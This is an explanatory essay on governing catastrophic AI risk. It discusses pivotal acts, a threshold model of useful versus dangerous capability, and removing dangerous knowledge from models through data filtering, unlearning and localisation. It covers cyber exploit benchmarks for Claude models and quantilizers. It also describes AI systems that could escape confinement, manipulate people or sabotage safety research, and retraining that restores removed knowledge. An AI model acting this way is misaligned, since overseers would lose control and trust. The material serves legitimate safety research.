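In 2019 Bostrom gave a more general reason why present institutions might fail. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people govern the world very differently. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) lists the three features of the present world that worry Bostrom. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible. Countries have no dependable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. And among billions of people with all sorts of motives, a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

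Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, but nobody knew beforehand that building a bomb had to be so expensive. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium is the main thing that keeps terrorists from building a bomb. If some cheap household material had worked as well, the police would have had to stop everyone who wanted to destroy a city.

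The hypothesis supports premise 1, since it describes threats that present institutions could not contain. It gives much less support to premise 2, because Bostrom's own remedies are institutions. One is preventive policing, with enough surveillance to catch anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. He thinks that existing technology, used to the full, could already deal with a considerable share of the cases in which small groups are the danger. His example of the most intensive policing is a society in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" and officers watch the feeds. Nielsen responds that people would then be safe from destruction but living under Big Brother.

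A powerful AI system might also bring such a threat closer. Nielsen's main concern about superintelligence is that it could discover cheap, simple ways to cause enormous destruction. Human scientists found the known threats slowly. A superintelligence might find new ones ten or a hundred times faster, while much of the defence would still depend on how quickly institutions could act. In an earlier talk, Nielsen argued that the fundamental danger is the raw power such a system confers, whether or not it goes rogue. On this view, a well-behaved superintelligence could add to the state risk it was supposed to end.

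Nobody knows whether such cheap methods exist, but Nielsen thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that they don't. He also points out that the answer depends on more than physics. A fire is much less destructive in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade, and a virus is much less dangerous to people who are immune to it. A world can therefore become less vulnerable without losing any knowledge.

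### Strong AI as a defence against hostile AI

In the best-known version of the necessity argument, the threat is another AI system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this case in a 2022 essay. *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's revised version of the essay, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the broad abilities of a person. Yudkowsky expects that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world with AGI, five others will be able to as well. He assumes that any of them could do it by accident, because nobody yet knows how to give AGI safe aims.

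If this argument is right, a careful developer can't solve the problem by building something weak and harmless. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is harmless too, but building one doesn't stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. The developer would have to use its lead for a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to end the danger. His standard example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train and run AI. He says he doesn't advocate this. He expects every real candidate to be politically unacceptable, so he uses an example that slightly overestimates how powerful the act would have to be.

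Yudkowsky then claims that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning an act that would prevent others from building a destructive AI and that a system could perform while too weak to be dangerous. Part of his reasoning is that if an act is easy enough for a weak system, people could probably carry it out today without AI. If it is too hard for people, the system has to find plans that they could not have found, and use them against opponents about as capable as its makers. He thinks a system able to do this is already dangerous.

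He also doubts that anyone can give a system only the useful skill. An algorithm that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. A system that could hunt down every GPU would probably need to build microscopic machines and operate them all over the world, and even a developer who wanted only that use would get the others as well. He also points out that people have looked for a way for a weak system to stop these threats, and nobody has named one.

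### The threshold model

Suppose N is the capability needed to stop a particular threat, and D is the capability at which a system becomes dangerous. A system can stop the threat without being dangerous only if N is below D. If N is 60 and D is 80 on some scale, a developer can stop the threat with a system at 70 and build nothing stronger. If N is 80 and D is 60, every system strong enough to help is also strong enough to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky claims that N is never below D when the threat is somebody else's AGI.

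Yudkowsky's dilemma leaves out tasks that are too large for people but not too difficult for them. Thousands of copies of a competent programming system could check more code in a month than all human experts together, even if no copy had an idea that an expert couldn't have. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, is some evidence that a stronger model can help in this way. But secure software would not prevent a rival from training a dangerous system on its own computers. So N may be fairly low for many cyberattacks but very high for the threat he has in mind.

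N also depends on politics. If every government wanted to stop advanced chip production, they would hardly need AI to do it. Yudkowsky's high estimate assumes that other developers and their governments will resist. A serious accident or better evidence of danger could make them more cooperative, which would lower N without any technical progress.

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the possible gap between N and D a "sweet spot". Systems in this gap are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't take power from humanity, given the measures people have taken to prevent it. D depends on those measures, so it can move. Better computer security, monitoring for rogue systems and defences against engineered diseases make it harder for an AI to seize control, so a more capable system can still be safe. Weaker AI can help build these defences, and each improvement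 may make it safe to use a somewhat stronger system for the next one.

Restricting a system's access raises D too, but it can also raise N, because a confined system may need more ability to achieve the same result. The following invented numbers illustrate how this can work for a threat to computer networks.

| What the system may do | N | D | Is there a safe and sufficient system? |
|---|---|---|---|
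| Act freely on the internet | 60 | 50 | No |
| Answer only yes or no to its operators | 95 | 90 | No |
| Propose software patches, which people check and install | 65 | 80 | Yes, between 65 and 80 |

The last arrangement works because patching needs little freedom and people can check the result. It is much less suited to destroying all GPUs, because the system would have to act in the open and against resistance. Access restrictions may also stop working at high levels of capability. Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently intelligent system could get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to carry out physical work, or manipulate anyone it could exchange messages with. Restricting access could then raise D only up to a limit.

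Disposition can move the threshold further, because a system that is able to destroy the world poses little danger if it reliably chooses not to. Yudkowsky accepts that such a system is possible in principle. He compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its designers' precautions work, while a weak system is safe whatever its aims. He is pessimistic because he believes developers have to get a system's aims right on the first dangerous attempt, since a sufficiently bad failure would leave nobody to try again. The statement that N is never below D therefore rules out weakness as a source of safety, but not other sources such as disposition.

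Bad dispositions can also make a system less useful. Carlsmith worries that a system with aims of its own might sabotage safety research while doing other work normally, or that people might be unable to judge whether its safety research is good. Such a system could exceed capability N and still not provide the protection.

Even if there is a real gap between N and D, capability may rise through it too quickly. Suppose that capability rises by 10 points a year, N is 60 and D is 70. Developers then have one year in which their systems are both useful and safe. Defences that raise D to 90 extend this to three years. If AI begins to speed up AI research and capability rises by 40 points a year, the three years shrink to nine months. Anthropic described such a gap in software security only a month before it announced Mythos Preview, which closed the gap.

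Carlsmith suggests that if developers can hold back only for a limited time, the sweet spot may be a good point to do it, because they could use the time and the AI to improve their defences. He admits that people have good reason to distrust a plan to develop AI quickly and stop just before it becomes too dangerous. Holding back earlier might also make it easier to hold back again later, since governments and companies would have had practice.

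A single scale of capability is a simplification. A system might be excellent at proving that software is correct but bad at manipulating people, so its place on the scale would be a poor guide to its danger. One reader of Carlsmith's essay also objected that the strongest system a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be very different from the strongest one it will deploy safely in practice. D is lower for a careless company than for a careful one with the same system, and everyone else's survival may depend on the careless one.

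### One decisive act or many smaller ones

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak system could by itself prevent everyone else from building a destructive AI. But he argues that although the world may still need a large change of direction, several states, companies and other institutions can each bring about part of it. He calls this a *pivotal process*.

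Critch argues that the intention to perform a pivotal act would do harm long before anyone performed it. If a laboratory plans to destroy everyone else's chips, its competitors have reason to fear that it will do something drastic and perhaps end the world by mistake. They will then rush to perform a pivotal act of their own first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Critch notes that a chief executive might wonder whether such employees would one day use the system against the company for their own idea of the greater good.

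This fear makes the single act harder in both parts of the threshold model. Rivals who expect an attack will hide and protect their chips, which raises N. They will also develop their own systems faster and with less care, which leaves less time to make any system safe. States might respond with force, since an attempt to disable a country's computers would look like an act of war whatever the motive. A planner making a calculation like the one about timing would have to add the chance of such a conflict to the one-off risk.

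A system that can prevent everyone else from building AI is dangerous even if it works, because it gives its owners, or itself, control over everyone else. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay about how the next few years could go wrong, raises concerns about safety measures that hand more control to a "good" AI or keep advanced AI for a privileged few. It describes a future controlled by AI or by a small, unelected group as bad even if people are rich.

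Critch describes an "AI immune system" as an example of a change that many institutions could share. The whole internet becomes much more secure, and a worldwide network of devices can send electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the devices, and several governments might install them, each in its own territory. He thinks this would cause less alarm than one laboratory doing everything alone, because the change would come piece by piece.

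In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the example of destroying GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that a vague proposal only sounds gentler. Another commenter thought that a pulse emitter would in practice be a kind of missile, and asked what would happen if the system detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, where a false alarm could start a war.

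These objections seriously weaken the case for the immune system, but they don't show that a single act would be better. Every question about who controls the emitters applies at least as much to one laboratory with a machine that can destroy all GPUs. Critch argues that a distributed process is safer to attempt, but he does not claim that it will succeed, and it clearly needs a level of coordination that governments have rarely managed so far.

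Carlsmith adds that such a process needn't involve a dramatic step. Many people and AI systems could each make a modest improvement in security, monitoring or alignment research, which he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". He quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who similarly says that searching for single pivotal acts leads to unrealistic pictures of what AI laboratories should do. The idea weakens the argument from the failure to find a weak act, because people looking for one decisive act would have passed over hundreds of small ones. The small ones may still add up to too little. Two hundred improvements to computer security, for example, wouldn't stop a determined rival with its own data centre, so some other measure would have to.

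### What could take the place of a powerful system

Nielsen's comparison with fire directly challenges premise 2, since societies rely on building codes and alarms rather than a superhuman firefighter. In the threshold model, measures like these lower N, because a society with good defences needs less help from AI, and raise D, because the same defences hinder a hostile system. They are the only measures discussed so far that move both thresholds in the right direction.

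But somebody has to pay for protective measures. Nielsen observes that markets provide safety well when customers notice harm quickly and know whom to blame. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, fell by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Markets do much worse when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. A landlord who installs air filters against a future pandemic bears the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit, so landlords may not install them unless something like a fire code requires it.

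Hardening may also take too long to stop a sudden threat. A city can't rebuild its ventilation in the weeks after an attack. This is the best reason to take premise 1 seriously, but it is also a reason to start early, since a defence already in place doesn't have to be built quickly. Nielsen admits that nobody has a convincing programme for making the world safe from superintelligence, though he expects that a serious disaster would make governments willing to do things that now seem unrealistic.

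Surveillance can give the warning that slow defences need. It is already part of fire safety, aviation safety and nuclear inspection, but it also gives power to the people watching. Nielsen hopes that cryptography can reduce this problem. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen encrypted orders for dangerous sequences, so that the checkers would never see the customers' research. Similar methods could let inspectors confirm a fact about a nuclear warhead without learning its design. He doesn't think that anyone yet knows how to build a whole surveillance system that protects people from both catastrophe and the authorities.

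Treaties have had some success against nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945, partly because a bomb needs rare material and the countries that have it guard it fairly well. Nielsen counts at least two occasions when one person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange, so the record is less reassuring than it looks. Still, people have lived with this extreme threat for 81 years without a more powerful machine to remove it.

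A treaty on AI could restrict advanced chips in the way that nuclear treaties restrict plutonium. In his essay, Yudkowsky doubts that this would work, because GPUs are everywhere and better algorithms keep reducing the number that a developer needs. He argues that restraint by the leading developers only postpones the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. Yet MIRI, which is best known for denying that a weak system could save the world, now relies on governments to do it and asks them for something close to such a stop. MIRI's *The Problem* calls on them to halt development, and puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if they don't respond aggressively and soon.

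## Removing dangerous knowledge and skills from a model

In targeted capability reduction, a developer tries to remove one dangerous ability from a model, such as knowledge of how to make a virus more infectious, and keep the rest. If this works, the model can still translate contracts, write software and answer a nurse's questions about flu, but it is little help to a bioterrorist. Much less would be lost than under a worldwide halt, which would give up everything that more advanced AI could do.

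*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing that control over capabilities should be a goal separate from alignment, distinguishes removing a capability from suppressing it. Suppression changes a model's behaviour much more than its capability. A model that has learned to refuse questions about viruses still contains the answers, and someone with enough skill may be able to get them out, which would be impossible if the developer had removed the knowledge.

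The difference is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers cannot monitor how people use them or recall the copies, so any protection has to be inside the model.

### Filtering the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The model picks up facts about virology because some of the documents contain them. Developers can filter out those documents before training so that the model never learns the facts. To measure the effect, researchers compare the filtered model with an otherwise identical one trained on the unfiltered data.

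In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They wanted the models to lack "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous ones.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms taken from about 24,000 texts on biothreat subjects. About 92 per cent of documents passed this check and went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, then classified the rest to determine which to remove. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the main model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document that failed the first, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the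 main phase of training.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biothreat subjects. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four options, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, though a method applied after training lowered those scores further.

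The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

But a vaccine researcher needs related abilities. The general tests included high-school and college biology but left out virology and medical genomics, because these overlap too much with the dangerous questions. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much the filter reduces the model's usefulness to scientists in the fields closest to the dangerous material. Worse, some of that loss is counted as improved safety. For example, one WMDP-Bio question asks which virus-based carrier is good at delivering genes to both dividing and non-dividing cells, and a model that gets it wrong appears safer even though gene therapists need to know the answer.

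The removal lasted fairly well. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining aimed at restoring the knowledge as models protected by the best methods applied after training. They also did not regain it when the researchers retrained them on unrelated text, as a company might to adapt a model to its own work. O'Brien and colleagues admit that they did not try a very large amount of retraining in absolute terms. They think an attacker would find good training material harder to get than computing power, but they did not test this.

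A model can also use facts it never learned if it is given them. The researchers wrote 1,000 more questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models then did well, much like the unfiltered one. This is a serious limitation of filtering now that many models can search the web, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right page may not need the model.

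At about the same time, a team at Anthropic filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on what was left. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that this removed 33 per cent of the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities, while preserving useful abilities. For example, if guessing scores 25 and the unfiltered model scores 40, the filtered model would score 35.

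### Why filters take out too much and too little

Dangerous documents are rare, so even an accurate filter removes many harmless ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100,000 of 100 million documents are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It removes 95,000 dangerous documents and nearly 5 million harmless ones, and misses 5,000 dangerous ones.

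A second check reduces one of these errors but increases the other. If it restores 90 per cent of the harmless documents but also 5 per cent of the dangerous ones, the number of harmless documents lost falls to about 500,000 and the number of dangerous documents in the training data rises to 9,750. Whether that is too many depends on how many examples a model needs to learn something, and more capable models may need fewer.

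*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents, to remove less of the training data. A long article on hospital ventilation might lose two sentences about a pathogen and keep everything else. In the experiments, medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering tokens reduced the unwanted ability as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to other abilities, and it became more effective as the models got larger. It required few resources, withstood deliberate retraining and worked with imperfect labels.

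The paper still describes filtering as "a blunt instrument". The developer wants to remove whatever makes the model better at a dangerous task, but the classifier learns to recognise a topic, and the two often differ. A newspaper report about an outbreak may name a pathogen in every paragraph without explaining how to grow it. A general laboratory manual may be very useful to someone making a weapon, even if it never mentions one.

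The trend with size also may not continue. The paper suggests that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a few that a user supplies. Filtering would then improve with model size up to a point and get worse after that.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the training data, using a language model to rewrite the biothreat texts so that they were wrong. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

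### Unlearning after training

Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run, and a developer who finds that it missed something may have to repeat the run. Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer supplies a forget set, with examples of what the model should forget, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. Further training then changes the parameters so that the model does badly on the forget set and about as well as before on the retain set. Developers use the same tests as for filtering, but compare the result with the original model.

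O'Brien and colleagues used a method called *circuit breaking*, which trains small additions to the network. These additions preserve the network's internal activity when the model reads harmless texts, but push that activity in an unrelated direction when it reads texts in the forget set. The aim is to disrupt the model's processing of the dangerous subject so much that it can't produce a sensible answer.

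At first, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. Models scored lower with it than with filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on the version without options, and the effects on general ability were similarly small. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also made models struggle to answer even when the prompt contained the answer.

But the protection from circuit breaking did not last. Deliberate retraining brought the knowledge back much sooner than in the filtered models, and even retraining for harmless purposes quickly weakened the protection. This suggests that circuit breaking mostly suppresses knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier comparison by Jain and colleagues, who liken the effect of such training to a thin wrapper around abilities that have hardly changed.

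How quickly a model relearns a subject is a better test of removal than its score on the day of release. A model that never knew the subject has to learn it from the beginning, so if a supposedly ignorant model recovers after very little training, the knowledge was probably still there. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, nobody yet has a rigorous way to certify that a capability is absent rather than missed by the tests.

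Filtering and circuit breaking work well together because filtering leaves little knowledge to recover, while circuit breaking makes it harder for the model to use facts that someone gives it. Models with both protections resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either alone. No combination resisted every attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

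A language model normally spreads what it learns across the whole network, which makes any one subject hard to remove. *Knowledge localisation* is meant to prevent this during training. The developer keeps the dangerous documents but labels them, and reserves some of the model's parameters for the dangerous subject. Training on a labelled document changes only the reserved parameters. After training, the developer deletes these parameters by setting them to zero and checks what the model has lost.

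According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), localisation handles bad labels better than filtering does. Accurate labels are hard to obtain for so many documents, and with filtering, the whole model learns from every dangerous document that the classifier misses. With localisation, the reserved parameters already specialise in the dangerous subject, so they also tend to take in what the model learns from unlabelled documents on it, an effect called *absorption*. Deleting these parameters then removes some of what the model learned from the documents that the classifier missed.

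One of the paper's experiments removed knowledge of biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, localisation gave a better trade-off between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering did. The model also relearned biology much more slowly than one treated with an unlearning method. This is encouraging for a method designed to handle imperfect labels, but biology as a whole is far more than any developer would want to remove, and it is much easier to label than the dangerous part of virology.

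Localisation would also give a developer two models from one training run, since the version before deletion still has the knowledge. The developer could offer that version to vaccine laboratories and the other to everyone else, but would have to guard the first much more carefully.

### Facts, attitudes and general skills

These methods work best on precise facts. For example, a model can hardly guess which mutation made a certain virus spread between ferrets, and only a few documents report it, so a model trained without those documents won't learn it.

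O'Brien and colleagues discuss other researchers' attempts to make models less toxic by filtering toxic text out of the training data. The resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. A model doesn't need rare knowledge to be rude, and one that has seen little abuse may be worse at recognising it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that filtering can remove knowledge but not a disposition. Only a few experiments have tested this guess so far, but it fits their results and is consistent with the reason for measuring knowledge and disposition separately.

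Skills that come from general reasoning are even harder to remove. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model may be able to work out a missing fact by combining harmless ones it still knows. Filtering out an explanation of a known attack on a program doesn't stop a model from rediscovering the attack if it can read the program and find the flaw. To prevent that, the developer would have to make the model worse at understanding programs, the skill most of its customers pay for.

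Biology requires both factual knowledge and reasoning. The results of a particular experiment are facts, as are many details of laboratory technique. Predicting what an untested mutation will do is closer to reasoning, and a model will probably get better at it as it gets better at biology in general. Filtering may therefore protect better against a novice repeating known work than against a skilled group trying to make something new.

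Some researchers conclude that removal is futile, because knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to take out one piece without damaging general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that removal needn't be perfect. Most people who would misuse a model have limited time, money and skill, so making the ability hard to recover already stops many of them. This is a good answer when recovery is hard, but a much weaker one for skills that return by themselves in the next, more capable model.

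### Evo 2 and the viruses it never saw

Evo 2, an open-weight biology model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned from about 9 trillion DNA letters from all the main branches of life. The developers excluded from the training data any viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants) so that the model would not help anyone design a dangerous virus. In their tests, the model did very badly on the sequences of these viruses, as intended.

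The exclusion is easy to apply because databases usually record what a virus infects, so nobody has to judge thousands of sequences one by one. Viruses that infect bacteria stayed in the data, so the model kept knowledge that may help with treatments for bacterial infections.

The disadvantage is that the boundary depends on which hosts a virus infects rather than how dangerous it is. Adeno-associated viruses infect people but are not known to make them ill, so gene therapies such as Zolgensma use them to carry genes into a patient's cells. A scientist who wants to improve the virus's outer shell, for example so that it reaches muscle better or provokes less of an immune response, can expect little help from Evo 2. The same is true of a plant scientist who studies a viral disease of cassava.

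A more careful boundary would keep knowledge of adeno-associated viruses in the model and exclude knowledge of the worst human pathogens. It would protect less, because skills learned on one virus carry over to related work on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, includes a test of whether the model can predict which altered shells of an adeno-associated virus will still package their genetic material. Gene therapists would value this skill, but Anthropic uses the test, among others, to judge whether a model could help develop new biological weapons.

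Biosecurity researchers later reported that further training had restored part of the model's missing ability. Scientists with a legitimate project can do the same, though it takes a well-equipped gene-therapy laboratory some time and effort, and a small one without machine-learning staff rather more.

### Attempts to hold back cyber skill

Software security is the hardest case, because skill at hacking grows out of skill at programming. Anthropic has still tried to separate the two. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. It did not explain what it had done or how well the efforts worked.

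Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the model's system card, reports that Opus 4.7 reproduced 73 per cent of the known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 74 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as notably better at software engineering, so one would expect its cyber score to rise too. The lack of a rise may mean that the attempt to reduce its cyber skills worked.

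On Anthropic's Firefox test, however, the new model got at least partway to an exploit in 35 per cent or more of attempts, up from about 23 per cent. Full exploits remained very rare for both models. Measuring the effect of the reduction would require comparing Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained without it, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include that comparison.

Anthropic described a simpler policy for its next models in the series. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) says the company intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. The models still got better at these tasks, which Anthropic attributes to their greater general ability. The figures below come from the Firefox test, with 250 attempts per model and the company's safeguards switched off.

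| Model | At least partial success | Full working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% |

In about three months, the Opus models went from almost never completing an exploit to doing so in more than half of attempts. If Anthropic had relied on leaving out cyber training to keep this skill from ordinary users, the protection would have lasted one or two releases.

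Still, the omission may have slowed Opus 5's progress in exploiting flaws. On OSS-Fuzz, a test in which a model has to find a flaw without hints and then exploit it, Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4 per cent of targets, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and 38.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. But Opus 5 achieved the most serious kind of exploit on only 4 targets, while Mythos 5 did so on 13.

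Weaker programming probably doesn't fully explain that gap, because Opus 5 beat every other model on one demanding software benchmark. Exploiting flaws seems to take some practice beyond general coding, and a developer can apparently withhold that practice. This would be fairly good for defenders, who get most of the ability to find flaws with less of the ability to attack. But the evidence is only suggestive, because Mythos 5 may differ from Opus 5 in many other ways.

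The gap in exploit scores also matters less in practice than it appears to, because a model can be clearly worse at exploiting browsers and still be just as dangerous to a badly protected firm. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated attacks against small company networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. These networks contain outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords, so an attacker can make a lot of progress without writing a difficult exploit.

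Anthropic relies mainly on separate classifiers that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, switching these on cut the share of CyberGym flaws that Opus 4.8 reproduced from 78.8 to 1.0 per cent. Blocking, unlike removal, leaves the skill in the model, so the company can lift the block for security professionals or change what it blocks. With Opus 5, it decided to let all users search source code for flaws, because programmers need to do this to write secure software.

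### What the public gains and what researchers lose

Whether removal is worthwhile depends on how bad the prevented harm would be, how likely it is and how much useful work goes with it. Suppose that a biology model would bring a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people, which averages 1,000 deaths a year. The same model speeds up vaccine research and other work on viruses enough to save 2,000 lives a year. A filter removes 80 per cent of the help to attackers and 30 per cent of the help to researchers. (These numbers are invented too.)

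If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, the filter prevents 800 deaths a year on average and causes 600, so it is worth having. If the chance is only 1 in 20,000, it prevents 400 and still causes 600, so the public is better off without it. Nobody can estimate the chance of such an attack well enough to know which case applies.

A more precise filter makes the answer depend less on that estimate. If it removes only 10 per cent of the help to researchers, it leads to 200 deaths a year, and it is worthwhile as long as the chance of an attack is above 1 in 40,000. Token-level filtering and localisation are valuable mainly because they can make a doubtful trade-off worthwhile without anyone having to settle how likely bioterrorism is.

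Researchers may also lose less than the tests imply, because a filtered model can still use facts that the user gives it. An experienced vaccine scientist knows which papers matter and can supply them. A novice who wants to cause an outbreak often doesn't know what to look for, and is the person a knowledgeable model would help most. Filtering therefore hinders the novice more than the scientist, as its designers would want. But it does much less to stop an expert with bad intentions, and it also puts students at a disadvantage.

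Removal is a worse trade-off in software security. Security staff need to find flaws every day in code that no paper describes, so they cannot make up for a weak model by giving it documents to read. Meanwhile, attackers regain the skill as general models improve. Removing a model's knowledge of particular attack tools might not weaken it much, but it would leave the more dangerous ability to find new flaws.

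The case for removal also depends on how people access the model. Siddiqui and colleagues consider controlling the training data the most robust protection for open-weight models, because users can remove any filter around the model and may be able to reverse later training. A company that runs a model on its own computers has other options, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, and it could give vaccine researchers access to knowledge that removal would deny them. Even then, O'Brien and colleagues consider filtering the training data a useful second layer of protection in case someone gets past the classifiers.

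They also suggest that such a company could keep the dual-use knowledge it filters out in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users, such as a vaccine laboratory. This would work for facts, which a database can hold, but not for a skill such as finding where a program will break by reading it.

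## Limiting a system's autonomy and how hard it pursues a goal

Developers who leave a dangerous skill in a model can still limit how freely the model uses it. For example, a hospital could let an AI system diagnose any fault in its computer network but forbid it to change anything without a technician's permission. Such limits are meant to increase *controllability*, the degree to which authorised people can direct, correct or stop a system. They leave the system's knowledge intact but can make the system less useful.

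### What a rule can cost

A short argument suggests that safety rules tend to have a price. Let A be the set of all plans that a system could carry out, and let S be the plans in A that obey a certain rule. If U(a) measures how well plan a achieves the system's goal, then:

max U(a) over S ≤ max U(a) over A

This holds because the best plan in S is also in A. Suppose the hospital's network crashes. The fastest repair takes 20 minutes but switches off the monitors in intensive care, and the fastest repair that leaves them on takes 30. A rule that protects the monitors then adds ten minutes. If the fastest repair already leaves them on, the rule adds no time. The rule can't make the best plan faster in either case.

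The essay *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* makes the stronger claim that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent achieves even more of it unsafely. The essay presents this as probable, not proven. The inequality doesn't prove it, because its two sides can be equal.

The inequality also compares only the best possible plans, which real systems rarely find. If the hospital's system usually finds a repair that takes 45 minutes and leaves the monitors on, the rule about monitors changes nothing. A rule requiring the system to try each repair on one computer first might even reduce the average to 40 minutes by preventing mistakes. But a rule that doesn't slow repairs today may slow them later, when a better system could otherwise find the 20-minute plan.

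A lower score is also not always worse for people. In an example from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), someone tells an AI system to win money on the stock market, and the system ignores whether it causes a crash. A rule against crashing the market may reduce its winnings, but its owner probably never wanted money made by causing a crash.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Rules protect only against dangers that somebody thought of. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, presented a design called a *quantilizer*, which needs no list of forbidden acts. It starts from a trusted distribution, which assigns each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected usefulness, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches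 zero it comes to pick the most useful action every time.

Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do. Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never below zero. The quantilizer throws away all but a fraction q of the probability, then scales up the rest so that it adds up to one again. This makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before. (An action on the boundary may gain less.) Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the result as follows:

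Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives the bound:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of an action drawn from the trusted distribution. The quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm can't be more than 1/q times as large.

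For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, with usefulness scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and exactly one of them causes a disaster with a cost of 1. The trusted cost is then 0.001.

| q | Plans kept | Average usefulness | Highest possible expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

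The expected harm reaches these limits only if the disastrous plan is among those the quantilizer keeps. That can easily happen, since a plan may score well for the same reason that it is dangerous, as with the repair that saves time by switching off the monitors. The method is attractive because nobody has to know which plan is the dangerous one.

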